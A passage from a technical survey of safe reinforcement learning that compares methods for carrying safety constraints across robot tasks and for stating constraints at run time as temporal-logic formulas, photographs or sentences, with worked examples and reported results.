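2. Raise λ if that policy's cost is above the limit, and lower it if the cost is below.

With a limit of 3 in the sweeping example, λ settles at 3.4, where both policies score 5.6. Using A on 40% of trips and B on the rest gives an average cost of exactly 3. (The printed update compares the limit with the policy's reward instead of its cost, evidently by mistake.)

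This mixture exists only in the calculation. The action rule is deterministic, so near the start of a trip it favours A if λ is slightly below 3.4 and B if λ is slightly above. SFT-CoP re-estimates λ during the trip, which can correct the choice later. But each estimate, like Cao and colleagues' switch, applies the full limit to the cost still to come and ignores the cost already incurred.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the new policy can fall short of the best one. The bound grows with the difference between the new task and the most similar old one, the error in λ and the prediction errors. It multiplies these terms by 2/(1 − γ), which is 40 for the discount factor of 0.95 in one of their experiments. The bound applies to reward minus cost weighted by λ, so a policy can meet it and still violate the constraint if extra reward makes up for the violation.

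### When the features or the old policies fall short

Suppose part of the loading bay is wet and each step on the wet floor costs 1. Neither feature records wetness. If 8 of policy A's 10 bay steps are wet, a robot that learns the cost weights from A's trips will set the bay's weight at 0.8 and predict a cost of 3.2 for policy B, even if B's four bay steps are all dry. The error is worse if the robot learns from B's dry trips, because it will set the weight at 0 and predict no cost for A, whose true cost is 8. Adding a wetness feature helps only if the robot can work out how often each old policy steps on the wet floor, and the stored totals do not include that number.

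A robot that isn't told the weights also has to learn them from the costs it incurs. In SFT-CoP's setting, the agent sees only the reward and cost of each step, so it may have to enter a new hazard to identify it.

The features must also express the reward for each goal. For example, a reward for reaching bay 7 requires a feature, or a combination of features, that identifies bay 7.

The method also assumes that some mixture of the old policies meets the new limit. In the sweeping example, a limit of 0.5 violates this assumption because even B has a cost of 1. The estimate of λ then rises without bound, as it does for an infeasible goal, and the robot eventually takes whichever action has the lowest predicted cost. The task may still be feasible, since a policy that switches between A and B mid-trip could have a lower cost than B, but the old policies no longer give a usable value of λ.

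### Three domains with fixed hazards

SFT-CoP's theory allows the cost function to change from task to task. As described, its experiments change only the rewards or the goal.

| Domain | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Four-Room, a 13-by-13 grid | The values of three types of object, over 128 tasks | The traps |
| Reacher, a two-jointed arm | The target, with 4 positions in training and 8 in testing | Six unsafe circles |
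| A Safety Gym room | The values of two buttons, over 4 tasks | Two traps, one of them around a button |

In Reacher, half of the targets are at the centre of an unsafe circle. The reward per step is 1 − 4x at distance x from the target, so it is 1 at the centre and 0.76 at the circle's edge, 0.06 away. Staying inside the circle has a discounted cost of 1, and the limit is 0.1, so a safe policy has to stop short of the target. If a goal-conditioned policy were scored only on arrivals, this correct behaviour would count as a failure.

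Feng, Zhang and colleagues compared SFT-CoP with two methods that also transfer successor features. SFQL adds the cost to the reward with a fixed weight, and RaSFQL penalises variation in the return. SFT-CoP generally had the fewest failures. RaSFQL also avoided harmless objects that gave a reward only 5% of the time, because it treats an uncertain reward as a risk. Two constrained algorithms without transfer performed poorly, mostly because they had too few training steps. On Reacher, one of them needed about 350,000 steps to learn a safe policy, but each task allowed only 100,000.

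Many of SFT-CoP's failures came from random exploration. When the researchers switched exploration off after the 64th Four-Room task, failures almost stopped. Fixing the multiplier λ at 0 or 1 led to more failures than estimating it. A version that estimated λ but did not choose among the old policies failed about as often as the full method but earned less reward. This suggests that λ provided most of the safety and the old policies most of the reward.

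### A safety critic trained on an easier task

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) transfer a prediction of failure instead of a set of policies. Their agent first practises where failures are tolerable, such as in simulation or at low speed. A safety critic learns the discounted probability of failure using Cao and colleagues' formula for their cost critic, with c replaced by I(s), which is 1 if the state s is a failure, such as a fall, and 0 otherwise.

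The agent then learns the real task using this critic. At each step it samples several actions, discards those whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold ε, and chooses among the rest. If every action exceeds the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. Training also uses a multiplier to make the policy propose safer actions.

Early in training the agent behaves recklessly, so even a cautious action is often followed by a fall, and a critic trained on this behaviour would rate almost every action as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on episodes in which it already filters the actions. They also pick actions with a risk just below ε, so that the critic learns where the boundary between safe and unsafe actions lies.

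The practice task and the real task may have different rewards, starting states and physics, but they must share the states, the actions and the failure indicator. The critic can therefore carry over a rule against breaking plates, but not a rule about the bedroom that depends on the task. The proof that every policy stays safe while learning the new task makes four further assumptions:

- The critic's predictions are exact for everything it has experienced.
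- The probability that an action leads straight to a failure is either zero or above ε.
- The practice data cover every state and action that occurs in the new task.
- Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.

Srinivasan and colleagues do not claim that their experiments meet these assumptions. The third is especially hard to meet because a new task usually takes the agent to new states, and they name unfamiliar inputs to the critic as a problem for later work. The guarantee also covers only the *discounted* probability of failure. With γ = 0.9, a fall that is certain to happen in 30 steps has a predicted risk of about 0.04, so a threshold of 0.05 would allow it.

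The experiments used three simulated domains: a walker crossing a narrow bridge between lava pits, a four-legged robot and a five-fingered hand. The four-legged robot practised at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to run at 0.4. With a safety critic, it fell in about 5% of episodes while learning, roughly a third as often as with the same algorithm without the critic. The walker fell in 1% of episodes. The hand practised turning a cube and then had to turn it further. It dropped the cube less often with the safety critic than with any other method, although the unconstrained algorithm became better at the task.

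The threshold ε also worked as an adjustable limit. The walker went around the lava at ε = 0.05 and crossed the bridge at ε = 0.2. But the best values of ε and γ depended on the domain, and the researchers had to tune them during practice because tuning on the real task would be unsafe.

These tests made a familiar task harder without changing what counted as failure. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues object in *MESA* that learned risk measures do not transfer easily to new environments.

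### Working out the task from its costs

*Cost-aware Offline Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning with Robust In-Distribution Online Task Adaptation* (Guan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks that share the same states, actions, physics and reward, but have different cost functions, which define what counts as unsafe. The agent learns from recordings of several tasks. At test time it isn't told which task it faces, so it has to infer this from the costs it incurs.

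COSTA trains an encoder that turns a set of recorded steps into a short code z for the task. The policy and the critics take z as an input. However, the encoder can learn to tell tasks apart without using the costs. Suppose one task forbids the walkway and another forbids the loading bay. Safe recordings of the first task show the robot in the bay, and safe recordings of the second show it on the walkway, so the robot's position is enough to distinguish them. If the robot then enters the bay at test time, the encoder will output the code for the task that forbids the walkway, even if every step in the bay has a cost of 1.

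COSTA prevents this by relabelling costs. It first learns a separate model of each task's cost function. For each set of recorded steps, it then creates two altered sets:

- The same steps with another task's costs, which the encoder must place far from the original.
- Another task's steps with this task's costs, which the encoder must place close to the original.

After relabelling, position no longer identifies the task, so the encoder has to use the costs. The cost models are the weak point, because relabelling uses each one to predict costs in places that its own task's recordings may never reach. Guan, Xue and colleagues adjust the weight of this part of the training according to the models' training error, but that error doesn't measure mistakes in places that the task's data don't cover.

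At test time, COSTA tries codes saved from training, up to ten per task. It stops each trial trip once the accumulated cost slightly exceeds the limit, and gives priority to trips that earned a high reward within the limit. It then uses the steps from the best trips to compute the code for the final policy. With three tasks and ten codes each, the robot could make 30 trial trips and reach the limit on most of them.

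The experiments used six environments with simulated walking robots. The tasks differed in where the robot could go or, in CheetahVel, how fast it could run. The table gives the final policy's cost as a multiple of the limit, averaged over tasks. FOCAL is an existing method that trains its encoder without the relabelled costs.

| Environment | COSTA | FOCAL | FOCAL, told the task | One policy without a task code |
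|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntDir | 0.40 | 4.00 | 0.44 | 2.59 |
| CheetahVel | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 1.73 |
| AntWalk | 0.09 | 5.42 | 0.11 | 7.93 |
| CheetahWalk | 0.00 | 8.51 | 0.72 | 14.20 |
| AntCircle | 0.58 | 2.78 | 0.92 | 3.21 |
| AntGoal | 0.75 | 2.28 | 0.60 | 1.14 |

The last column reports results for a single policy that has to serve several cost functions without information about which one applies. Its average cost exceeded the limit in every environment. FOCAL met the limit in every environment when it was given the task, but exceeded it in five when it wasn't. Its policies could therefore behave safely, and the violations came from failing to identify the task.

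Without relabelling, COSTA's cost rose from 0 to 5.21 times the limit in CheetahWalk but barely changed in AntDir. In AntDir, choosing among the trial trips mattered more than relabelling. When COSTA instead averaged the codes from all the trips, its cost rose to 4.50 times the limit.

The test tasks seem to have been the training tasks with their labels hidden, because the version of FOCAL that is given the task label uses that task's training data. The results therefore show that COSTA can recognise a familiar cost function, but not that it can handle a new one. If a new task forbade something that no training task did, every saved code could lead to violations, and COSTA would select the least bad one. Because the tasks share a reward, the goal never changed along with the cost. In AntGoal, for example, the robot heads for a fixed target past different obstacles.

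### Guarantees during adaptation

COSTA limits the cost of each trial trip but offers no proof that the final policy is safe. Researchers in safe meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises on many tasks so that it can learn the next one quickly, try to provide such proofs. *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Khattar, Ding and colleagues, bounds the constraint violations averaged over tasks. As with a pooled limit, one task can still violate its constraints much more than the average.

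*Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* uses an update rule designed to satisfy the constraints at every step of adaptation to an unseen task. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) start from policies learned in training, where the agent may practise freely, then refine them on the test task and prove that this refinement is safe. They also prove that no algorithm needs substantially less experience on the test task than theirs.

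### Telling the policy which task it faces

If the operator knows the task, the policy can take a description of it as an input. *CDCP* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single driving policy this way from recordings of several tasks. In the problem statement, each task has its own cost functions and limits, and the policy must meet the limits on every task. These limits are equivalent to the goal-dependent limit d(g), with tasks in place of goals.

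CDCP is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a plausible result remains. It generates a sequence of 32 actions, and the car carries out only the first before the model plans again. The model receives the recent states, a text description of the road and traffic, and a short excerpt from an expert's trip on the same task. The operator also requests a total reward and a total cost, as with CDT, the transformer that imitates trips with those totals.

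At each denoising step, the model estimates the noise three times: with the reward request (ε_R), with the cost request (ε_C) and with neither (ε₀). It combines them as

ε̂ = ε₀ + κ(ε_R − ε₀) + κ(ε_C − ε₀)

where κ sets how strongly the requests steer the result. To avoid impossible requests, Guan, Zhang and colleagues scale the requested reward down by a fixed factor.

The nine tasks come from the MetaDrive simulator and combine three types of road with three traffic densities. The easy roads have curves, the medium ones have T-junctions and crossroads, and the hard ones have roundabouts and ramps. The cost limit was 25 on every task.

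For comparison, the researchers extended five existing methods to all nine tasks. They added a task code to the state for three single-task safe methods (CPQ, COptiDICE and CDT) and added cost requests to two diffusion methods (DD and MTDiff).

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ, extended | −3 | 0.6 | 0 of 9 |
| COptiDICE, extended | 178 | 39.8 | 8 of 9 |
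| CDT, extended | 108 | 22.2 | 3 of 9 |
| DD, extended | 64 | 21.5 | 0 of 9 |
| MTDiff, extended | 247 | 30.3 | 5 of 9 |
| CDCP | 270 | 23.1 | 1 of 9 |

The extended CPQ had identical results at every traffic density, so its car probably hardly moved. The extended CDT met the limit on average, but only because low costs elsewhere offset its costs of 31 to 37 on the three easy roads. CDCP exceeded the limit on only one task, with a cost of 25.2. On several other tasks, its average cost was just under 25 with a standard deviation of 5 to 8, so many individual trips probably went over. The results use the best model from each of three training runs, which tends to make every method look better than it is.

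CDCP responded to changed cost limits without retraining. Its average cost was 29.3 at a limit of 30, 19.9 at a limit of 20 and 1.3 at a limit of 0. The model could also take a different limit for each task, but these tests used the same limit for all nine.

To test CDCP on unseen tasks, Guan, Zhang and colleagues trained it in sparse and medium traffic and tested it in dense traffic. It met the cost limit on the medium and hard roads and came close on the easy one. On the medium road, its reward was 230 and its cost 22.4, compared with 238 and 18.8 when training included dense traffic. Performance therefore fell only modestly, but the model had already trained on all three types of road and received excerpts from expert trips in dense traffic. Most methods also had lower costs in dense traffic than in sparse traffic, so the unseen tasks were not the harder case for safety.

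The driving rules were apparently the same in all nine tasks: reach the exit at a suitable speed, avoid collisions and obey traffic rules. The costs differed because the roads and traffic did, so these results provide little evidence about transfer to a task with a new rule. *Safe Robot Control through Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Scale Distribution Debiasing* (Li, Wang and Zhao, 2026) also reports zero-shot adaptation with a diffusion policy trained on several robot tasks.

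## Experiments that supply the constraint at run time

If a new task forbids something that no earlier task did, a robot that learns rules from costs may have to break the new rule to discover it. The user could instead state the rule along with the goal. Researchers have tried expressing such rules as logical formulas, photographs and sentences. Their methods measure safety by the worst moment of a trip instead of by accumulated cost.

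### Recording the worst moment

Let h(s) be a number that is positive in states that break the rule and zero or negative in all others. The reachability value of a state is the highest h that the robot will encounter from there on:

V_h(s) = max over t ≥ 0 of h(sₜ), starting from s₀ = s

The trip is safe exactly when this value is zero or below. The name comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a control engineering method for finding the states from which a system can no longer avoid failure. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained some of their safety critics to predict the same quantity.

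Suppose the warehouse robot must stay at least 0.5 metres away from people, so h(s) is 0.5 minus the distance to the nearest person. On one trip the distances are 3, 1.2, 0.4 and 2 metres, so the values of h are −2.5, −0.7, 0.1 and −1.5. The reachability value at the start is 0.1 because the robot came 10 centimetres too close. If it had stayed at 0.4 metres for ten steps, the value would still be 0.1, whereas a cost of 1 per unsafe step would have added up to 10.

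A reachability value needs no cost budget because it doesn't add up costs along the route. The threshold is zero whether the goal is 5 steps away or 200. The designer still has to choose the 0.5 metres, but that is a physical distance that doesn't depend on the route. However, the measure ignores how long a violation lasts. It also shares the main drawback of a cost limit of zero, which is that a goal is infeasible if every route to it breaks the rule, even briefly.

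If the robot always takes the safest action, the value satisfies

V(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of V(s′) }

which is the worse of the present moment and the best available future. Learning algorithms usually add a discount factor to make training stable:

V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{ h(s), min over a of V(s′) }

As with accumulated cost, discounting can hide a distant violation. Suppose h is −1 in safe states and 1 in unsafe ones, and the robot can't avoid a violation k steps from now. The discounted value is then 2γᵏ − 1. With γ = 0.99, this is negative for k above 68, so the robot appears safe although it is certain to violate the constraint.

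### Formulas that combine a goal and a constraint

In the method of Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, the user writes the goal and the constraint as a single formula in linear temporal logic. The formula's building blocks are propositions, which are either true or false in each state, such as "the robot is in the bedroom". A labelling function, which the method assumes is known, lists the propositions that are true in any state. Besides "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), the logic has operators for time:

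- F a: a is true at some point.
- G a: a is true at every step.
- a U b: b becomes true at some point, and a is true at every step before that.

For the household robot, "¬bedroom U study" means "go to the study without entering the bedroom on the way," and "F bedroom" means "go to the bedroom." The formulas can therefore forbid entering the bedroom under one goal and permit it under another, which a cost function without a goal input cannot do.

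The method, GenZ-LTL, converts the formula into a Büchi automaton, a graph whose nodes record how much of the formula the robot has completed. Each arrow is labelled with a set of propositions, and the robot moves along it when exactly those propositions are true. Some nodes are marked as accepting, and the robot satisfies the formula if it keeps returning to one of them forever or, for a task that ends, reaches one and stays there. A search through the graph finds the arrows that bring the robot closer to an accepting node and the arrows that make success impossible. The labels on the first kind give the robot something to reach and those on the second give it things to avoid, which together form a reach-avoid problem.

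The policy learns to solve one such pair at a time and never trains on a whole formula. The algorithm draws a pair at random and gives the robot a reward of 1 for reaching the target. It sets h to 1 if the robot enters anything on the avoid list and to −1 otherwise. When the robot succeeds, the algorithm draws another pair, and a violation ends the episode. On a floor with non-overlapping regions in four colours, there are only 4 × 2³ = 32 pairs, although a user could combine them into any number of formulas.

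The number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of colours. Guo and colleagues avoid much of this growth by removing the colours from the policy's input. Suppose the robot's distance sensor has three beams, pointing left, ahead and right, and reports a separate set of distances for each colour. If the target is magenta, the policy receives magenta's distances as its "reach" input. If yellow and green are forbidden, with distances of (2, 6, 8) and (5, 3, 9) metres, the policy receives the smaller distance on each beam, (2, 3, 8), as its "avoid" input. The input stays the same length however many colours there are, but this works only if the robot senses every colour in the same way.

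### One formula from start to finish

One of the test formulas was

¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta)

The robot has to reach either a magenta region or a place where blue and green overlap, and it must not enter yellow before it gets there. The numbers in step 3 are invented.

1. The automaton has a start node and a finished node. Reaching magenta, or blue and green together, moves the robot to the finished node. Entering yellow makes success impossible, and anything else leaves the robot at the start node.
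2. The search finds two pairs: reach the overlap while avoiding yellow, or reach magenta while avoiding yellow.
3. For each pair, the method computes V_r − λV_h, where V_r is the predicted reward, V_h the reachability value and λ a multiplier that depends on the state and the pair. Suppose λ is 0.1 and V_h is −0.9 for both, while V_r is 0.8 for the overlap and 0.6 for magenta, because the blue and green regions are closer. The scores are 0.89 and 0.69, so the robot heads for the overlap.
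4. In the experiment, the blue and green regions never overlapped, so the robot couldn't succeed. It gives up after a time limit, set somewhat above the longest time that any pair took at the end of training. The method marks the pair as unsatisfiable.
5. The robot turns to magenta, still avoiding yellow. When it arrives, the automaton moves to the finished node and the task is complete.

The failed attempt wastes time but doesn't violate the formula, because yellow was forbidden throughout. The baseline methods could not switch targets and mostly got stuck. GenZ-LTL can also get stuck, since it chooses one pair at a time without looking ahead. When it runs out of pairs, it reports failure, even though a different order might have worked.

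In another test formula, (F blue) ∧ (¬blue U (green ∧ F yellow)), the constraint changes during the trip. The robot must avoid blue until it reaches green, and must visit blue afterwards. The reach-avoid pairs change when the automaton moves to a new node, so the same policy first avoids blue and then heads for it.

### Results on unseen formulas

Guo and colleagues trained agents in a grid world of letters and in a plane of coloured regions, then tested them on 16 formulas. They ran 100 trips per formula with each of five trained agents, placing the letters and regions at random. The table compares GenZ-LTL with DeepLTL, an earlier method whose policy takes a whole sequence of targets as input. The task with the four-legged robot is a harder version of the coloured-plane task.

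| Test | GenZ-LTL success | GenZ-LTL violations | DeepLTL success | DeepLTL violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, simpler formulas | 98% | 0% | 87% | 0% |
| Letters, harder formulas | 95% | 0% | 76% | 1% |
| Colours, simpler formulas | 99% | 1% | 91% | 4% |
| Colours, harder formulas | 98% | 1% | 87% | 3% |
| Four-legged robot, simpler formulas | 95% | 4% | 9% | 23% |
| Four-legged robot, harder formulas | 93% | 2% | 0% | 10% |

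The researchers also report results for each formula, whereas most of the experiments on new goals did not report results for each goal. No formula had a violation rate above 2% with the simpler robots, but the highest rate with the four-legged robot was 9%.

Patrol tasks, which never end, give a robot more chances to break a rule. On trips ten times as long as those in training, GenZ-LTL had to keep visiting blue and green while avoiding yellow and magenta. It broke the rule on 7% of trips, compared with 39% for DeepLTL.

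The formulas were new to the agents, but most of the pairs within them were not, because training draws from the full set of pairs. The harder test added colours the agent had never encountered. With up to ten colours, it succeeded on 91% to 96% of trips and broke the rule on 2% or 3%. The policy could treat red like yellow because its input doesn't identify colours. Guo and colleagues say that propositions observed in a different way, such as the robot's speed or heading, remain an open challenge. The household robot's speed limit near its destination would be one of these.

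### Safety for every pair, or on average

The objective that Guo and colleagues state requires V_h to be zero or below for every pair and every starting state from which the robot can succeed safely. Those states aren't known in advance, so the algorithm instead constrains an average over randomly drawn pairs and the states that the policy visits.

Because h is −1 in safe states, a pooled limit of zero is less strict here than it is for costs, which can't be negative. The worst value of h on any trip is either −1 or 1, so the average is at most zero if no more than half the trips contain a violation. With two equally common pairs, a policy could satisfy the constraint while breaking the rule on every trip for one pair and never for the other. If h were 0 in safe states, the same limit would rule out practically all violations.

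The final version of the algorithm partly closes this gap. Its multiplier λ is a network that takes the state and the pair as inputs, so it can penalise a pair with many violations more than the rest, much like the λ(g) that separate cost limits require. A flexible enough multiplier would enforce the constraint for each pair separately, but this one is a small network that has to generalise, and the paper doesn't prove that it enforces every constraint.

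Even a separate constraint for each pair would be weak when outcomes are uncertain. The safety network learns by regression on worst values of −1 (no violation) and 1 (violation), so for a violation probability p it should predict 2p − 1. The constraint requires this prediction to be at most zero, which allows any violation probability up to one half. The measured violation rates are far lower, possibly because a violation ends the episode and the agent loses all further reward. The test results are therefore stronger evidence for the method than the constraint is.

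### A photograph of the forbidden outcome

Some outcomes are easier to show than to define as propositions. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that sweeps objects across a table. One task requires the arm to keep a region clear, and the next requires it to collect the objects there and keep a different region clear. For each task, the user supplies a photograph of objects in the forbidden region.

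AnySafe is a safety filter, so it works with any policy or with a person at the controls. It builds on a world model, a network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how an action will change that state. The world model also turns the user's photograph of the forbidden scene into a latent state. A second network, the failure projector, then converts both latent states so that their similarity reflects how close the current scene is to the forbidden one. The similarity score ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

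The reachability value is now the highest similarity to the photograph that the robot will reach even if it does its best to avoid the forbidden outcome. If the proposed action keeps this value below a threshold, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, a fallback policy takes over and moves the robot away from the forbidden outcome.

The filter can't train on the user's photograph because it doesn't exist yet, so Agrawal and colleagues treat every recorded image as a possible constraint. They draw a starting state and a constraint image at random, then train the filter within the world model's predictions. This resembles hindsight relabelling, but it substitutes constraints rather than goals. The similarity score provides the formula that such relabelling needs. The researchers raise the discount factor from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training, so by the end distant dangers are discounted very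 little.

### What the calibration guarantees

Agrawal and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs few assumptions about the data, to set the threshold for how much similarity is too much. To do this, they use pairs of images that people have labelled as showing the same failure.

Suppose there are 99 such pairs and the user accepts missing 10% of failures. The method ranks the pairs from most to least similar and sets the threshold at the similarity of the 90th. A new pair that comes from the same source and also shows the same failure has at least a 90% probability of reaching the threshold.

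This guarantee is an average over pairs. If the scores were unreliable for one photograph in ten, the measure could miss every failure for those photographs and still catch 90% overall. The guarantee also assumes that users choose photographs like those in the calibration data. It covers only missed failures, not harmless scenes that the measure wrongly flags.

Most importantly, the guarantee covers the similarity measure but not the filter's value function. The measure compares the present scene with the photograph, but the filter must act earlier, based on a prediction of where the robot is heading. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this and apply the threshold to the value function, assuming its errors are small.

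They also prove that with a perfect value function, changing the threshold after training gives the same unsafe states as training with the new threshold from the start. This holds because subtracting a constant from every score lowers each maximum and minimum by the same amount. The user can therefore make the filter stricter without retraining it, but the proof doesn't bound the errors of a learned value function.

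### Comparison with filters for one constraint

The first test used a simulated car that drives at constant speed in a 3-metre square and can only steer. The photograph showed the car at one position in the square, and everything within half a metre of it was forbidden. The researchers could compute exactly which states were unsafe, meaning those from which the car could no longer avoid the forbidden circle. They also started the fallback policy from 250 safe states and measured how often it kept the car safe.

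| Filter | Unsafe states classified as safe | Trips that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Exact positions, one constraint | 3.0% | 96.0% |
| Exact positions, any constraint | 5.0% | 98.8% |
| Camera, one constraint, classifier | 4.1% | 90.8% |
| Camera, one constraint, similarity score | 8.0% | 90.4% |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 83.6% |

(The paper calls the first measure the false positive rate. Its other figures imply that about 78% of states count as positive, so "positive" must mean safe.)

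AnySafe missed twice as many unsafe states as the camera filter that used a classifier for one constraint. This seems to be due more to the similarity score than to the ability to change constraints, because a filter for one constraint missed nearly as many as AnySafe when it used the score. The comparison isn't exact, since the fixed filters were tested only on a circle in the centre of the square, while AnySafe was tested on 50 different constraints.

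The guarantee does not cover all of the system's errors. Although the researchers calibrated the similarity measure to catch at least 99.5% of failures, the filter classified 8.2% of unsafe states as safe, and about one trip in thirteen ended in a failure that the car could have avoided.

Recalibration changed the size of the forbidden circle as intended. With thresholds for 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres. But 8% to 12% of trips still failed at each setting, so an average outside the circle doesn't mean every trip stayed outside it.

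In the second test, a person controlled a real Franka arm that swept small objects with a brush. The researchers recorded 30 sweeps that pushed objects towards a forbidden region, then replayed them with the AnySafe filter on. The objects came too close to the region in fewer than 2% of states. For comparison, the researchers trained three fixed filters, each for a different region, and assigned every photograph to one of them. This set of filters failed on many of the constraints.

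That result is expected because the fixed filters had not been trained for most of those constraints. A replayed sweep through the three regions gives a fairer comparison. When the photograph matched a region with its own filter, AnySafe's predictions resembled that filter's. When the photograph showed a place between two regions, AnySafe identified the danger and none of the fixed filters did.

AnySafe adapts only to images like those in the world model's training data, and Agrawal and colleagues leave unfamiliar constraints to later work. The projector also limits which constraints a photograph can specify. For the arm, the researchers trained the projector on object positions, using labels for 300 recorded sweeps, so a photograph of a broken plate would forbid any object in that part of the table, broken or not.

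### Constraints in a sentence

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) is the strongest recent study of constraints in natural language. Its safety filter takes two camera images, the robot's own position and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". An existing robot model, trained on images and language, converts these inputs into a vector, which a reachability critic uses to assess each proposed action. If the action is unsafe, the filter tries a set of alternatives and picks the safe one closest to the original. The researchers chose a separate filter partly because adding a safety instruction to the prompt of a current robot policy had little effect on its actions.

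The experiments tested the filter in simulation on 50 scenes per task. The robot had to place a block or wipe a table without touching the named objects, or stack blocks in the order given by a series of sentences. The controller that proposed the actions did not use the sentences. The table compares one filter for all sentences with a set of filters, each trained for one constraint.

| Task and measure | No filter | One filter per constraint | One filter for all sentences |
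|---|---|---|---|
| Placing: collisions | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Placing: success | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Wiping: collisions | 84% | 58% | 72% |
| Wiping: dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks: correct order | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| Stacking three blocks: full stack | 0% | 34% | 52% |

The filter for all sentences compares well with the separate filters except on wiping, but neither approach makes the robot safe. The best results are on stacking, where the sentence names the block to pick up and nothing dangerous happens if the robot picks another. The filter still collided on 46% of the placing trials and 48% of the wiping trials when the researchers replaced the sentence with a code and gave the filter the exact positions of all objects, so language isn't the only problem.

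The filter does respond to the named object. In another test, the controller drove the arm first towards the object to avoid and then towards one that the sentence didn't mention. In the placing scenes, the arm touched the named object in 26% of trials and the other one in 74%. With objects that the filter hadn't trained on, these figures were 52% and 60%, so the filter barely distinguished the forbidden object from the permitted one. In the wiping scenes, the difference narrowed only from 18 to 14 percentage points with untrained objects, but the arm hit the named object in 56% of trials instead of 38%.

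New colours caused less trouble, and the robot picked up three blocks in the correct order in 82% of trials when two of them had unfamiliar colours, and in 72% when both their colours and shapes were new. The researchers then asked for a cube of a certain colour when the only object of that colour was a cylinder. The robot picked the cylinders in the correct order in 64% of trials. Tabbara and colleagues point out that whether it should have done so depends on what the user wanted. Choosing the closest match may be helpful when stacking blocks, but it may protect the wrong object if the sentence is a safety rule.

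The sentences all followed a fixed template, and the filter handled only the kinds of constraint used in training. During training, the researchers computed h from the simulator's exact distances. This would be hard for a rule against spilling or toppling something, so they tested whether existing vision-language models could judge failures from images. They showed eleven models 250 images with a violation and 250 without. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95% of the safe images but only 56% of the violations. Four others classified at least 98% of the violations as safe. A filter trained on such labels would learn to allow much of what the sentence forbids.

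### What each form demands of the user

| Form | What the user provides | What must exist beforehand | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | A formula in temporal logic | A labelling function for every proposition | The formula is precise but doesn't match the user's intention |
| Photograph | An image of the forbidden outcome | A world model and labels for similarity | The system compares the wrong feature of the image |
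| Sentence | A sentence of a familiar kind | A way to compute violations during training | The system applies the sentence to the wrong object, or hardly at all |

A formula requires the most skill from the user and leaves the least to interpretation. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods like GenZ-LTL, notes that instructions in natural language can be ambiguous while formal ones have a precise meaning. That meaning depends on what the formula's propositions refer to. In one version of the benchmark's robot-arm task, they refer only to the gripper. In another, separate propositions cover the gripper and the rest of the arm. In either version, a formula that forbids only the gripper from entering the green region still allows the elbow to enter it.

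For the household robot, the formula "¬bedroom U study" is unambiguous once someone defines the bedroom's boundaries. A photograph of the robot in the bedroom is easier to provide, but doesn't show whether the rule covers that spot, the whole room or private rooms in general. The sentence "keep out of the bedroom" needs no preparation by the user, but the robot has to work out which room it refers to. The speed limit near the destination is harder to specify in any of these forms. A formula would need propositions for being close and being fast, a still photograph doesn't show speed, and Tabbara and colleagues trained their filter only on sentences about objects to avoid or grasp.

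With all of these methods, someone still has to decide which constraint each goal should have. The household robot's designer no longer has to set every room permission in advance, but the user has to set all ten each time the robot receives a task. Anything the user leaves out is allowed, so a user who sends the robot to the study and forgets to mention the bedroom has given it permission to enter the bedroom. Tabbara and colleagues chose this rule deliberately for their experiments, where the robot was free to hit any object that the sentence didn't mention.
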